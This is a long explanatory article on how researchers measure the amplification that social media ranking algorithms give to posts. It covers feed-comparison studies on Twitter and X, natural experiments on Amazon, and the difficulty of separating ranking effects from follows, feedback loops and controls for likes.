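Outside researchers can't set up a holdout of 11 million accounts, but they can record what two feeds would show the same person at the same moment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

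Tweets from the ranked timeline expressed more anger than those from the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets typically varied). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants were slightly more likely to want tweets like the ranked ones, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection.

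This design compares each person with themselves, so the audience and the accounts they follow stay the same. Behaviour also has no time to change between the two feeds, which nearly meets the fourth requirement. But the design covers only ten tweets at one moment, so it can't measure the effects of using one feed or the other for months. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

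Small decisions about counting affect what such comparisons show for individual authors. The preprint *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2023) measured an account's amplification by subtracting its number of tweets in the chronological timelines from its number in the ranked ones. An account that goes from 100 appearances to 150 gains 50, while one that goes from 1 to 11 gains 10, although the first account's amplification ratio is 1.5 and the second's is 11. Retweets also complicate the counts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which studied account visibility on Twitter in the same month, used data that recorded a retweet under the original author's name, so about 4,800 of the 12,200 accounts in the chronological feeds were accounts that the participants didn't follow.

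Amplification can also depend on the viewer. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) sorted participants and the accounts they followed by political leaning. For 51 far-left participants, the recommender amplified tweets from far-left accounts by about 22% (margin of error 5% to 43%). It reduced the visibility of tweets from right-leaning accounts by about 11%, though that estimate is compatible with no effect. An author can therefore gain visibility among some followers and lose it among others, and a single amplification ratio for the author averages the two.

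### A randomised trial on X

The most informative later experiment, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), combines both designs. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to the For you feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X had no part in the study, which 4,965 people completed. Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see under each setting, yielding 268,532 posts from each feed.

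The average For you post had 13,212 likes and the average Following post 2,781. A few hugely popular posts inflate both averages, but the medians were even further apart, at 933 and 40. The two feeds also contained different kinds of posts, and dividing one share by the other gives an amplification ratio for each kind:

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For you feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
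| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 |
| Conservative in content | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 |
| Liberal in content | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 |

These are shares of a fixed number of posts, so longer visits can't affect them. News organisations lost more than half of their share of the feed. This may be partly because a chronological feed helps accounts that post often, and Milli and colleagues also found that news outlets were much more dominant in that feed. Like the holdout result, Gauthier and colleagues' figures show the algorithm favouring conservative content, but the two studies measured different things, under different owners and with different versions of the algorithm.

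*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower comparison. It examines the For you and Following feeds of 715 Americans, collected in autumn 2024, to see which posts by followed accounts were more likely to reach For you. Software labelled the values each post expressed. Posts expressing values such as tradition and security were more likely to appear in For you, while posts expressing care for others or for nature were less likely to. Participants tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between their own values and those in the available posts. The correlation between their own values and those the algorithm amplified was −0.15. A preregistered replication found a similar overall pattern, but with a slight positive correlation for Republicans.

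Researchers outside the company can even choose the alternative algorithm themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the order of posts in people's X feeds without the company's help. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they did this in real time for 1,256 users during the 2024 election campaign. With this method, researchers can use X's ranking with one change as the baseline and study what a particular part of the ranking contributes, which a chronological baseline can't show because it removes the whole ranking at once.

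### Natural experiments

When researchers can't change the algorithm, an outside event sometimes changes traffic in a way that serves nearly as well. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) worked out how to use such events on Amazon in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*. About 30% of the visits to product pages in their data came through recommendations, but the recommender may not have caused them all. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat anyway. The researchers call a click causal if the visit would not have happened without the recommendation, and a convenience click otherwise.

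To separate the two, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while the number of people going directly to the products recommended beside them stayed about the same. The steady direct traffic suggests that no more people than usual already wanted the recommended products. Any extra clicks on the recommendations must then come from visitors who would not otherwise have gone there. The causal click rate is

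ρ = extra clicks on recommendations / extra visits to the product

Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day and 12 clicks on recommended books. One day it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks on recommended books, while direct visits to those books hold steady. The 1,000 extra visits produced 30 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. On an ordinary day, 100 visits should produce at most 3 causal clicks, so at least 9 of the 12 are convenience clicks.

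The data covered 23.4 million visits, between September 2013 and May 2014, by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their browsing history through a Microsoft toolbar. Sharma and colleagues counted a jump when a product's daily visits rose to at least five times each of their median, the previous day's figure and the previous week's average. They found 4,774 jumps and kept the roughly 90% for which direct traffic to the recommended products was steady enough. The causal click rate was about 3%, and about a quarter of the recommendation clicks were causal. If that share holds for all recommendation traffic, the recommender caused roughly 8% of visits. An earlier randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site found that recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%.

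The method depends on several assumptions:

- Steady direct traffic to a recommended product really does mean steady demand for it, and the jump affects that product only by bringing more people to the page where the recommendation appears.
- The people who arrive during a jump click on recommendations much as ordinary visitors do. In fact, people with a strong interest in the product's category were somewhat over-represented.
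- The products with jumps are typical. They were more popular than average and included a disproportionate number of e-books.

The researchers reran the analysis without the Christmas season and looked for signs that price cuts had caused the jumps. Neither check changed their conclusion. They regard their estimate as an upper bound because it concerns one product page at a time, whereas if Amazon removed every recommendation, shoppers would get used to searching harder.

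The one-quarter estimate shouldn't be applied to TikTok or X. The study covered only Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list, which wasn't tailored to the individual viewer. Shoppers who want a hat can search for one, but hardly anyone searches for an unknown creator's video, so recommendations probably cause a larger share of plays on a recommended feed. The distinction between causal and convenience clicks still applies, because a follower's play in For you is equivalent to a convenience click if the follower would soon have found the post in Following.

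### Users who affect one another

The usual analysis of a randomised trial assumes that treating one person doesn't affect another. This is often reasonable in a drug trial, but users in a holdout follow people who have the ranked feed. If the ranking shows a tweet to one of those people and they retweet it, the tweet can appear in a holdout user's chronological timeline. Statisticians call this interference. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are therefore not unbiased estimates of the ranking's effect.

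They expect interference to make the two groups look more alike, so the measured effect would be smaller than the true one. Suppose a video would reach 10% of users if everyone had a chronological feed, and reaches 21% now that nearly everyone has a ranked feed. Because ranked-feed users repost it, it also reaches 14% of the small holdout that has a chronological feed. The experiment would then give a ratio of 21 / 14, or 1.5, although the true ratio is 21 / 10, or 2.1. The measured effect would also be too small for posts that the ranking demotes, because fewer people see them and pass them on to the holdout.

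This is probably the usual direction, but it isn't certain. Authors who write for the ranked feed may produce posts that do well there and badly in a chronological one. If everyone had a chronological feed, these authors would write different posts, which might do better than their current posts do in the holdout. The measured ratio would then exaggerate the ranking's effect.

Interference most undermines claims about how a whole platform would look without its algorithm. Comparing feeds is sound when the question is only what one user's feed would contain under another setting, with everyone else's setting unchanged, because other people's retweets then belong in both feeds. Milli and colleagues answer this narrower question, as does the part of Gauthier and colleagues' study that compares the first 100 posts in the two feeds.

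### How long a trial has to last

Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a change. Authors also adapt. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers switched to sensational posts about crime. A trial of a few weeks will measure the first effect of a new ranking but miss most of the later effects.

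Twitter's holdout gave users longer to adjust, since by 2020 some of its members had spent four years without a ranked timeline. But Twitter kept improving its ranking during that time, partly by using the same experiment, so the figures describe the ranking in mid-2020. Huszár and colleagues also point out that holdout members still got personalised search results, trends, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. The follow suggestions help decide what appears in a chronological timeline.

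Gauthier and colleagues measured some of this adaptation. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to For you became more likely to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of the two groups, including the feeds that For you users would have seen had they switched back. The For you group's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no detectable difference to the accounts they followed. The feed comparison comes from a small part of the sample, but it shows how a ranked feed can change the chronological feed it is compared with. An experiment that moves long-standing For you users to a chronological feed will tend to underestimate the algorithm's effect, because the algorithm has already influenced which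 accounts they follow.

Stray and colleagues suggest changing the algorithm one country at a time, so that most people who influence one another get the same feed and authors have a reason to adapt. But a trial with a handful of countries loses much of the benefit of random assignment, because countries also differ in their news, elections and habits, any of which could explain a change in what people see.

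## The case that the causes cannot be fully separated

Experiments that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one use the chronological feed as a baseline for visibility without the algorithm. Critics doubt that this baseline is free of the algorithm's influence, because users follow accounts the platform once suggested, authors post what earlier rankings rewarded, and viewers have got used to what the feed supplies. If they are right, an amplification ratio measures only what the current ranking adds to the effects of past recommendations.

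There is also the arithmetical problem of dividing credit among causes that multiply one another's effects, which would remain even with a perfect baseline.

### Past recommendations in the baseline

The best-known statement of the baseline problem is *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, an essay by Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023). They note that people usually use "the algorithm" to mean the model that ranks the main feed. But a platform also has models that suggest accounts to follow, order search results and score posts for toxicity, along with hand-written rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts by one author. All of these affect what users see and therefore whom they follow, which in turn affects the main ranking. Lum and Lazovich conclude that the algorithm is the entire system.

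People who argue that the causes cannot be fully separated regard Huszár and colleagues' study of Twitter's holdout group as the best measurement of amplification on a real platform to date, but they object to treating its chronological feed as neutral. That feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it is neutral only if the user's follows are neutral.

Suppose two equally interesting authors start with 1,000 followers each, and the platform's "who to follow" box favours the first until that author has 3,000 followers and the second still has 1,000. The ranked feed then shows each author's posts to twice as many people as the chronological feed would, 6,000 for the first and 2,000 for the second. Both have an amplification ratio of 2, so an auditor would report equal treatment. The platform caused the threefold gap, but the ratio doesn't reflect it because the chronological baseline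 already includes it.

Researchers often build follows into the baseline in other ways too. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* compared the political mix of accounts in Twitter's ranked feed with the mix of accounts that participants followed. Right-leaning accounts appeared more often than this baseline predicted, and left-leaning ones less often. If Twitter's earlier suggestions had already shifted the political mix of participants' follows, the baseline includes that shift, and the true effect of Twitter's whole recommendation system could be larger or smaller than the reported one.

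The trial by Gauthier and colleagues showed that ranking changes which accounts people follow, although the evidence is limited. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who had switched to For you followed a conservative account at the end of the trial, compared with 8.0% of those who had not switched. The comparison includes only 556 people. However, the gap arose in seven weeks, and most users have had a ranked feed for years.

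### A simulation with a known answer

To show how far a contaminated baseline can mislead, Lum and Lazovich built a simulation in which they knew the right answer. It has 100 accounts with interchangeable interests. In every round, each account posts a number drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which stands for its interests at that moment. A post is relevant to a user if its number is close to the user's own. The algorithm fills each user's feed with the posts that have the lowest values of

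d − b × I

In this formula, d is the distance between the two numbers, I is 1 if the post comes from a favoured group of accounts and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the favour. The researchers picked the favoured group arbitrarily, so its posts are no better than anyone else's. The median distance between two such numbers is about 0.95, so with b = 1 a favoured post at a typical distance ranks level with an ordinary post that matches the user almost perfectly.

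In each round, each user has a 5% chance of following each account shown to them. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich measured amplification over the next five rounds by dividing the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked feeds by their appearances in chronological feeds.

When b was constant, the method found no amplification at any value of b. When the ranking was fair for the first 50 rounds, the same method gave a ratio of about 4 for the largest values of b. In another version, b was 1 for the first 50 rounds and then changed. If b fell to a small value, the ratio dropped below 1, which suggests that the platform was holding back accounts it was still favouring. If b rose to a very large value, the ratio was barely above 1.

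As a simplified example, suppose a biased ranking gives 10% of accounts 40% of the places in people's feeds, and users come to follow accounts in the proportions they have been shown.

| Ranking in the past | Ranking now | Favoured share of ranked feed | Favoured share of chronological feed | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Fair | Biased | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Biased | Biased | 40% | 40% | 1 |
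| Biased | Fair | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

A platform with a long-standing bias gets the same ratio as one that has always been fair. A platform that has just removed its bias seems to be suppressing the accounts it used to favour.

In the simulation, all accounts are alike and users follow them at random from their feeds. Real accounts differ in quality and appeal, and people choose the ones they like. Lum and Lazovich acknowledge both simplifications and explain that only so simple a world has an uncontroversial neutral baseline. The simulation also gives users no way to find accounts outside their feeds, while real people follow friends, football clubs and newspapers they knew before they opened the app. Each of these follows makes the real baseline less dependent on past rankings.

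The simulation therefore shows that a large bias can be invisible, but not how much bias is hidden on any real platform. Twitter's holdout is some evidence that the extreme case is unrealistic, because every major party in that study was substantially amplified, whereas a fully contaminated baseline would have given ratios near 1. Holdout users had never had a ranked Home timeline or had gone without one for years, so their follows were probably less contaminated than most people's.

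Lum and Lazovich suggest giving up the neutral baseline. For plainly harmful posts, they would count how many people see them, regardless of how many would have seen them under another algorithm. For fairness between groups, they would measure how unequally the platform distributes impressions and, as a check, how satisfied readers are with the posts they see. These measures don't require a counterfactual, but they don't show how much of any post's visibility the algorithm caused.

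### The same ranking rule with different candidates

Even if past rankings had never affected the follow network, the contributions of ranking and followers would still be hard to separate, because the value of a large following depends on the ranking rule. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* by simulating 1,000 users on a fixed network for 30 days, in hourly rounds. An active user has a 30% chance of publishing a post, a 50% chance of commenting and a 20% chance of reacting. Users who comment or react get a feed of 12 items from the last 36 hours and pick one at random. All posts are equally good, so differences in visibility come only from the feed rule, the network and luck.

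The researchers tried six feed rules. Three drew on everybody's posts. The other three gave priority to posts from followed accounts, and two of those reserved up to 60% of the feed for such posts. The main network was "scale-free", meaning that a few accounts have very many connections and most have few. The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequally impressions are spread among authors, from 0 if all authors get the same number to close to 1 if a few get nearly all of them.

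| Feed rule | Posts that at least one user saw | Gini coefficient among authors |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first, all posts | 38.5% | 0.32 |
| Most popular first, all posts | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| Posts liked by similar users | 99.4% | 0.26 |
| Newest first, followed accounts prioritised | 93.1% | 0.37 |
| Most popular first, followed accounts prioritised | 74.3% | 0.73 |
| Weighted mix of several signals | 97.6% | slightly above 0.37 |

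Both popularity rules produced great inequality, but they favoured different authors. When the rule ranked everybody's posts, a few authors won by luck, and having many connections didn't help. When it ranked posts within the follow network, the top 5% of authors by connections gained up to about 40 percentage points in the share of users they reached, compared with the newest-first version of the same feed, while authors with few or middling connections generally lost ground. A well-connected author's post can be a candidate for many people's feeds, and each extra reaction then improves its rank in all of them.

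On the platform that Morini and colleagues simulated, a large following adds almost nothing to visibility under one popularity rule and a great deal under the other, even though the network, the users and the popularity score are the same in both cases. Although the researchers could see everything, including posts that nobody was shown, there was no single figure for the contribution of followers. They warn against attributing the inequalities on real platforms to the recommender alone.

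Luck also mattered more under some rules than others. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, a post's reactions in its first two hours had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure, although the reactions were random. The correlation peaked at about 0.77 within the follow network and stayed below 0.03 when the feed relied on similar users.

The researchers repeated the tests on a random network, in which connections are spread more evenly, and on a scale-free one with tighter clusters of friends. The main contrasts held, although well-connected authors gained less on the random network. The size of the simulation mattered more than the type of network. As it grew towards 10,000 users, with the average user's connections growing in step, ranking posts by popularity within the follow network behaved more and more like ranking all posts by popularity, so the exact gap between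 the two rules is not a reliable estimate for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The simulated users also have no tastes, can't reshare posts and never change whom they follow.

### Dividing the credit

Four numbers are enough to show the arithmetical problem. Suppose a small account's post gets 100 views in a chronological feed and 500 in a ranked one, while a large account's post gets 1,000 and 5,000.

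| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Small account | 100 | 500 |
| Large account | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The large account's ranked post has 4,900 more views than the small account's chronological one. The number due to ranking depends on whether the analyst adds ranking or the larger following first, and both calculations are correct. If the analyst adds ranking first, views go from 100 to 500 and then to 5,000, so the analyst attributes 400 of the extra views to ranking and 4,500 to the following. If the analyst adds the following first, views go from 100 to 1,000 and then to 5,000, so the analyst attributes 4,000 to ranking and 900 to the following.

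The disagreement is over the 3,600 views that appear only when the post has both ranking and the larger following. Ranking alone would add 400 views, and the larger following alone would add 900. A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. This gives ranking (400 + 4,000) / 2 = 2,200 views and the following (4,500 + 900) / 2 = 2,700. Unlike the effects of removing one cause at a time, these shares add up to the total gain of 4,900. But splitting the 3,600 equally is a convention about fairness that the data don't require.

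The Shapley value also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. In the earlier example of the engagement loop, a video had 5,000 plays. Removing either the ranking or the content that people liked left 1,000, and removing the followers left none. With three causes, the Shapley shares are about 2,333 for followers, 1,333 for content and 1,333 for ranking. If the analyst instead treats followers and content as a single cause called "the author", ranking's share rises to 2,000, though nothing about the video has changed.

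On a ratio scale, the causes in the four-number example do separate. Ranking multiplies views by 5 for both accounts, and the larger following multiplies them by 10 with either feed. Together they multiply views by 50, and the order doesn't matter. In logarithms the two effects simply add:

log 50 = log 5 + log 10

This is a good reason to report amplification as a ratio, and it is why regressions on the logarithm of views are popular. But the order of counting stops mattering only because ranking multiplies both accounts' views by the same factor. If the ranked feed gave the large account 8,000 views, ranking would multiply its views by 8 and the other account's by 5, and the order would matter again. The order also matters for popularity ranking within the follow network, which favoured the best-connected authors in Morini and colleagues' simulation.

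### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The best-known attempt to divide the credit among these causes on a real platform shows how the choice of steps affects the answer. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who all worked for Facebook, studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, to find out why people see little news from the other political side, which they called cross-cutting news. Between July 2014 and January 2015, links to political and other serious news shared by friends could have appeared in these users' feeds about 3.8 billion times. The links appeared 903 million times and drew 59 million clicks.

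The researchers measured the cross-cutting share at successive stages. If people got news from random users, about 45% of it would be cross-cutting for liberals and 40% for conservatives. Among links that their friends shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. Ranking then made users slightly less likely to see a cross-cutting link than a like-minded one, and users were also less likely to click on it. Turning the friends' stage into the same kind of relative reduction gives this comparison:

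| Stage | Reduction for liberals | Reduction for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' sharing, compared with random users | 61% | 19% |
| Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Users' clicks | 6% | 17% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that the friend network mattered most and that individual choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. The second conclusion fits the results for conservatives, but for liberals ranking caused a slightly larger reduction than clicks did.

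The stages also overlap. The researchers say that Facebook's ranking used how often a person interacted with particular friends and how often users had clicked on links to particular websites, so the ranking row partly reflects users' earlier choices. The friends row may reflect earlier recommendations, because Facebook suggests people to befriend. Lum and Lazovich list this feature among a platform's other ranking models. The click figures adjust for a link's position in the feed, because people click less on links further down. If Facebook placed cross-cutting links lower, the clicks lost as a result appear in neither the ranking row nor the click row.

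*Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), a follow-up note about the study, accepts part of this. It says that people's behaviour may be caused by their networks, what their friends share and how they use Facebook, and it lists the effect of changing the ranking among the open questions. The table is a sound description of where cross-cutting news dropped out in 2014, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the ranking, because friendships and clicking habits would have been different too.

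The result also concerns the mix of news, not the amount. Only about a quarter of potential exposures became actual ones. Some of the rest never happened because people stopped scrolling, but the ranking determined which links they reached before they stopped. A ranking can therefore have a small effect on the balance between two groups of posts but a very large effect on the visibility of any single post.

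### Recommenders and authors that adapt

The recommender learns from what people do, including what they do during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an example. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform slightly raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost stopped for each user once a clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in an average user's daily feed.

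In the researchers' sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the boosted group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The campaign backfired, as night-time use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. After the boost ended, total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Over those eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the videos recommended to the boosted group than of those recommended to the control group, and videos about books made up a 2.4% smaller share.

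Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, so it had little chance to learn that they liked it. Users' responses to the clips gave it that information. The types of video that gained most were those that celebrity fans had already tended to see. If this is right, a game video that got extra views in June got them partly because of viewers' tastes, partly because of the recommender and partly because of a bedtime message in May.

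The explanation isn't certain. The figures imply that night-time use nearly doubled among people who saw a clip because of the boost, which is a lot for one short video. People who stay up later may also watch more games without the recommender having learned anything new. As evidence against this, the researchers found no change in live-stream viewing, which the boost didn't apply to. But they can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app. Random assignment makes the lasting increase in use more certain than the explanation for it.

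Adaptation also weakens the comparison between the boosted and control groups. The platform trains its models on everyone's behaviour, so the control group's feeds may have moved in the same direction. Luo and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since only a tenth of users were in the boosted group, and to make their estimates too low. A platform-wide change would leave no unaffected group to compare against.

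Viewers adapt as well. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, by Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes the recommender, viewers and authors as linked systems in which the output of each is an input to the others. One of its examples is a bored viewer:

attention next time = 0.5 × attention now + quality of the video shown

watch time = quality × attention

If one viewer's feed keeps showing videos of quality 2, their attention settles at 4. If another's keeps showing videos of quality 0.5, their attention settles at 1. A new video of quality 1 then gets a watch time of 4 from the first viewer and 1 from the second, even though its content and its place in the feed are identical. The whole difference comes from earlier recommendations, but an analyst who looked only at the present would attribute it to the audience.

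Authors may adapt most of all, because they can see which posts do well. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. This can distort measurements of the algorithm's effect. Suppose a cook posts five recipes and five kitchen disasters a week, and the ranked feed shows each disaster to three times as many people as each recipe. Disasters are 50% of the cook's chronological output and 75% of the impressions in the ranked feed, so the ratio of ranked to chronological share is 1.5. A year later the cook posts nine disasters and one recipe a week. Disasters are then 90% of the chronological feed and 96% of the ranked one, and the ratio has fallen to 1.07. The algorithm seems to have almost stopped favouring disasters,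 although the ranking hasn't changed.

The evidence that authors adapt is weaker than the evidence that recommenders do. Clementson's article is a commentary, not an experiment. Facebook publishers did switch to sensational crime stories, but one case doesn't show how common such changes are. Dean and colleagues note that most simulators of recommender systems ignore authors' decisions and treat the supply of posts as fixed.

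### What if the platform changed this now?

The usual reply is that few people need the total. A platform deciding whether to change its ranking has to start from today's follow network, however that came about, and so does a regulator. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, and the useful question is what would happen if people switched to it. Relative algorithmic amplification, which compares one algorithm with another, was meant for questions like this.

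Some of the paradoxes are less troubling when seen this way. In the table of favoured accounts, a platform with a long-standing bias has a ratio of 1. That ratio is badly wrong as a measure of the platform's fairness but right as a forecast, because moving everyone to a chronological feed tomorrow would leave the favoured accounts with the same 40%. Likewise, the small account in the four-number example gets 500 views with ranking and 100 without it, regardless of the order of counting.

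Marginal questions can also be answered for whole platforms, at least roughly. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) modelled how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. Their model separately estimates which posts each user saw and how likely the user was to retweet them. In 54 of 55 months, the model, which has six adjustable parameters, described the month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did. The exception was March 2020, when Covid-19 lockdowns began.

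The researchers then replaced the ranking part with a chronological feed and kept users' habits the same. On average, people retweeted 1.5 fewer posts a month. In every simulation with full coverage, they also spread their retweets over more accounts, and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more. Interventions that changed only users' behaviour affected this spread and overlap much less, partly because they applied only to untrustworthy sources. But one of them, short videos warning viewers about manipulative techniques, reduced retweeting by 1.6 posts a month per person, about as much as the chronological feed did.

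The study by Pisani and colleagues separates exposure from engagement less well than its title suggests. They had no impression data, so they estimated how many posts people saw from how much those people had retweeted before. Their simulated users can drop an account from one month to the next but can't take up a new one. The model also takes the actual posts as given, so it can't show how politicians would have changed their posts for a chronological feed. Its results apply to roughly the first month after a change of feed.

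Like the three contributions in the engagement loop, marginal answers also don't add up to the total, so an author can't use them to work out what fraction of a post's views is due to the platform.

They also become outdated as people adapt. If the platform with the long-standing bias switched to a chronological feed, the favoured accounts would keep their 40% only until users changed whom they followed, which might take years. Gauthier and colleagues detected no difference after seven weeks in their trial.

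## Whether likes and shares should be held constant

Feature models usually compare posts that have the same number of likes, comments and shares. Popular posts get more views on any platform, so a modeller looking for favouritism first removes the part of a post's visibility that its popularity explains. Critics object that the ranking partly determines how many likes a post gets, so comparing posts with equal likes removes much of the effect the modeller is trying to find.

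The critics are right that a post's placement affects how much engagement it gets. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 585 people and a simulated copy of Reddit's r/popular feed. Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone engaging with it by about 40%, although participants thought no worse of its relevance, trustworthiness or quality. If 50% of people would engage with a post at the top, about 38% would engage with it in the lower position.

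### A boost that the regression misses

Suppose one in ten viewers likes a video, whatever its subject, and the platform shows each video on one topic to 2,000 people and each video on any other topic to 1,000. Videos on the first topic get 2,000 plays and 200 likes each, and the others get 1,000 plays and 100 likes each. Both groups have ten plays per like.

Real videos vary more than this, so let ordinary videos have anything from a few hundred plays to many thousands, and let each topic video get twice the plays it would otherwise have had. A modeller then fits

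log plays = a + b × log likes + c × topic

where topic is 1 for videos on the topic and 0 for the rest. The best fit has b = 1 and c = 0, so the equation predicts every play count perfectly and the topic seems to make no difference. But a topic video with 200 likes is being matched with an ordinary video that reached 2,000 plays without help, whereas the topic video would have had only 1,000. If the modeller leaves likes out, e^c comes to 2, which is the right answer.

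In practice likes don't follow plays exactly, so an estimate that holds likes constant still includes some of the boost. If a video's likes depend only on its plays and on random noise, the modeller recovers a fraction 1 − r² of the true c, where r is the correlation between log likes and log plays among videos on the same subject. The #TulsaFlop study of TikTok found a rank correlation of 0.86 between likes and plays. Using that as r gives a fraction of about 0.26, so a platform that doubled a topic's plays would seem to have multiplied them by 2^0.26, an increase of about 20%. Comments and shares also grow with plays, so adding them to the equation would usually shrink the estimate further.

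In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) warn against controlling for something that lies between the cause and the outcome, which leads to what they call overcontrol bias. They also warn against controlling for a result of the outcome. Likes are both, because they increase a post's visibility and that visibility brings more likes.

Modellers may want only the direct effect, meaning any favour the platform gave a topic beyond the effect of its likes. Cinelli and colleagues agree that controlling for the mediator, here likes, can be appropriate for this. But it fails if something unmeasured influences both likes and plays. Video quality is an obvious candidate, since a funny video gets more likes and more plays from friends who send it to one another. A boosted video with 200 likes is likely to be less funny than an unboosted one with 200 likes, because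 the boost helped it get those likes. The unboosted one gets extra plays from friends, so the boost looks smaller than it was and could even look like a penalty.

Cinelli and colleagues give a medical example of the same trap. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reverses. This can happen even if smoking doesn't protect them, because when a non-smoker's baby has a low birth weight, the cause must be something else, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

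### The same totals without a boost

Now suppose the platform treats every topic alike, but viewers prefer one of them. The platform first shows each video to 500 people, then shows it ten more times for every like it got from them. An ordinary video gets 50 early likes and so 500 further showings. A video on the popular topic gets 150 early likes and so 1,500 further showings, but only 50 of the later viewers like it.

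| | Ordinary video | Topic video, platform boost | Topic video, audience taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes from the first 500 showings | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Further showings | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Likes from further showings | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Total plays | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total likes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Further showings per early like | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The two topic videos have identical public totals, so no choice of controls can give the right answer for both from those totals alone. A modeller who includes likes will find no favouritism, which is wrong for the boosted video. Leaving likes out will show that the topic doubles plays, but it would be wrong to blame the platform for this in the case of the video that people simply liked more.

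The early likes do separate the two cases. Viewers of the boosted video liked it at the ordinary rate, but the platform gave it three times the usual number of showings per early like. Viewers of the popular video liked it three times as often, and the platform gave it the usual number of showings per early like. Recording a new video's counts every few minutes might give a rough estimate of these figures. But the platform also picks the first 500 viewers. If it matches viewers to one topic better than to another, the early like rates will differ even if people enjoy both topics equally.

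Showing videos to people at random solves that problem. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides such data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in spring 2022, Kuaishou occasionally replaced a video in a user's feed with one drawn at random from a set of 7,583, without telling the user. The data cover 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 people and record 12 kinds of reaction, including likes and viewing time. The ranking did not determine who saw these videos, so it can't have influenced how readily people liked them.

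That is about 156 random showings per video, which is plenty for comparing topics but not many for judging one video. If 10% of all users would like a video, its measured rate would typically fall between about 7.6% and 12.4%. Random showings also measure the taste of the average user. Few users will like a chess video, but a platform that shows it to chess players isn't necessarily favouring it.

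A platform's own logs allow another check. In their study of celebrity bedtime clips on a Chinese short-video platform, Luo and colleagues split plays into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users played

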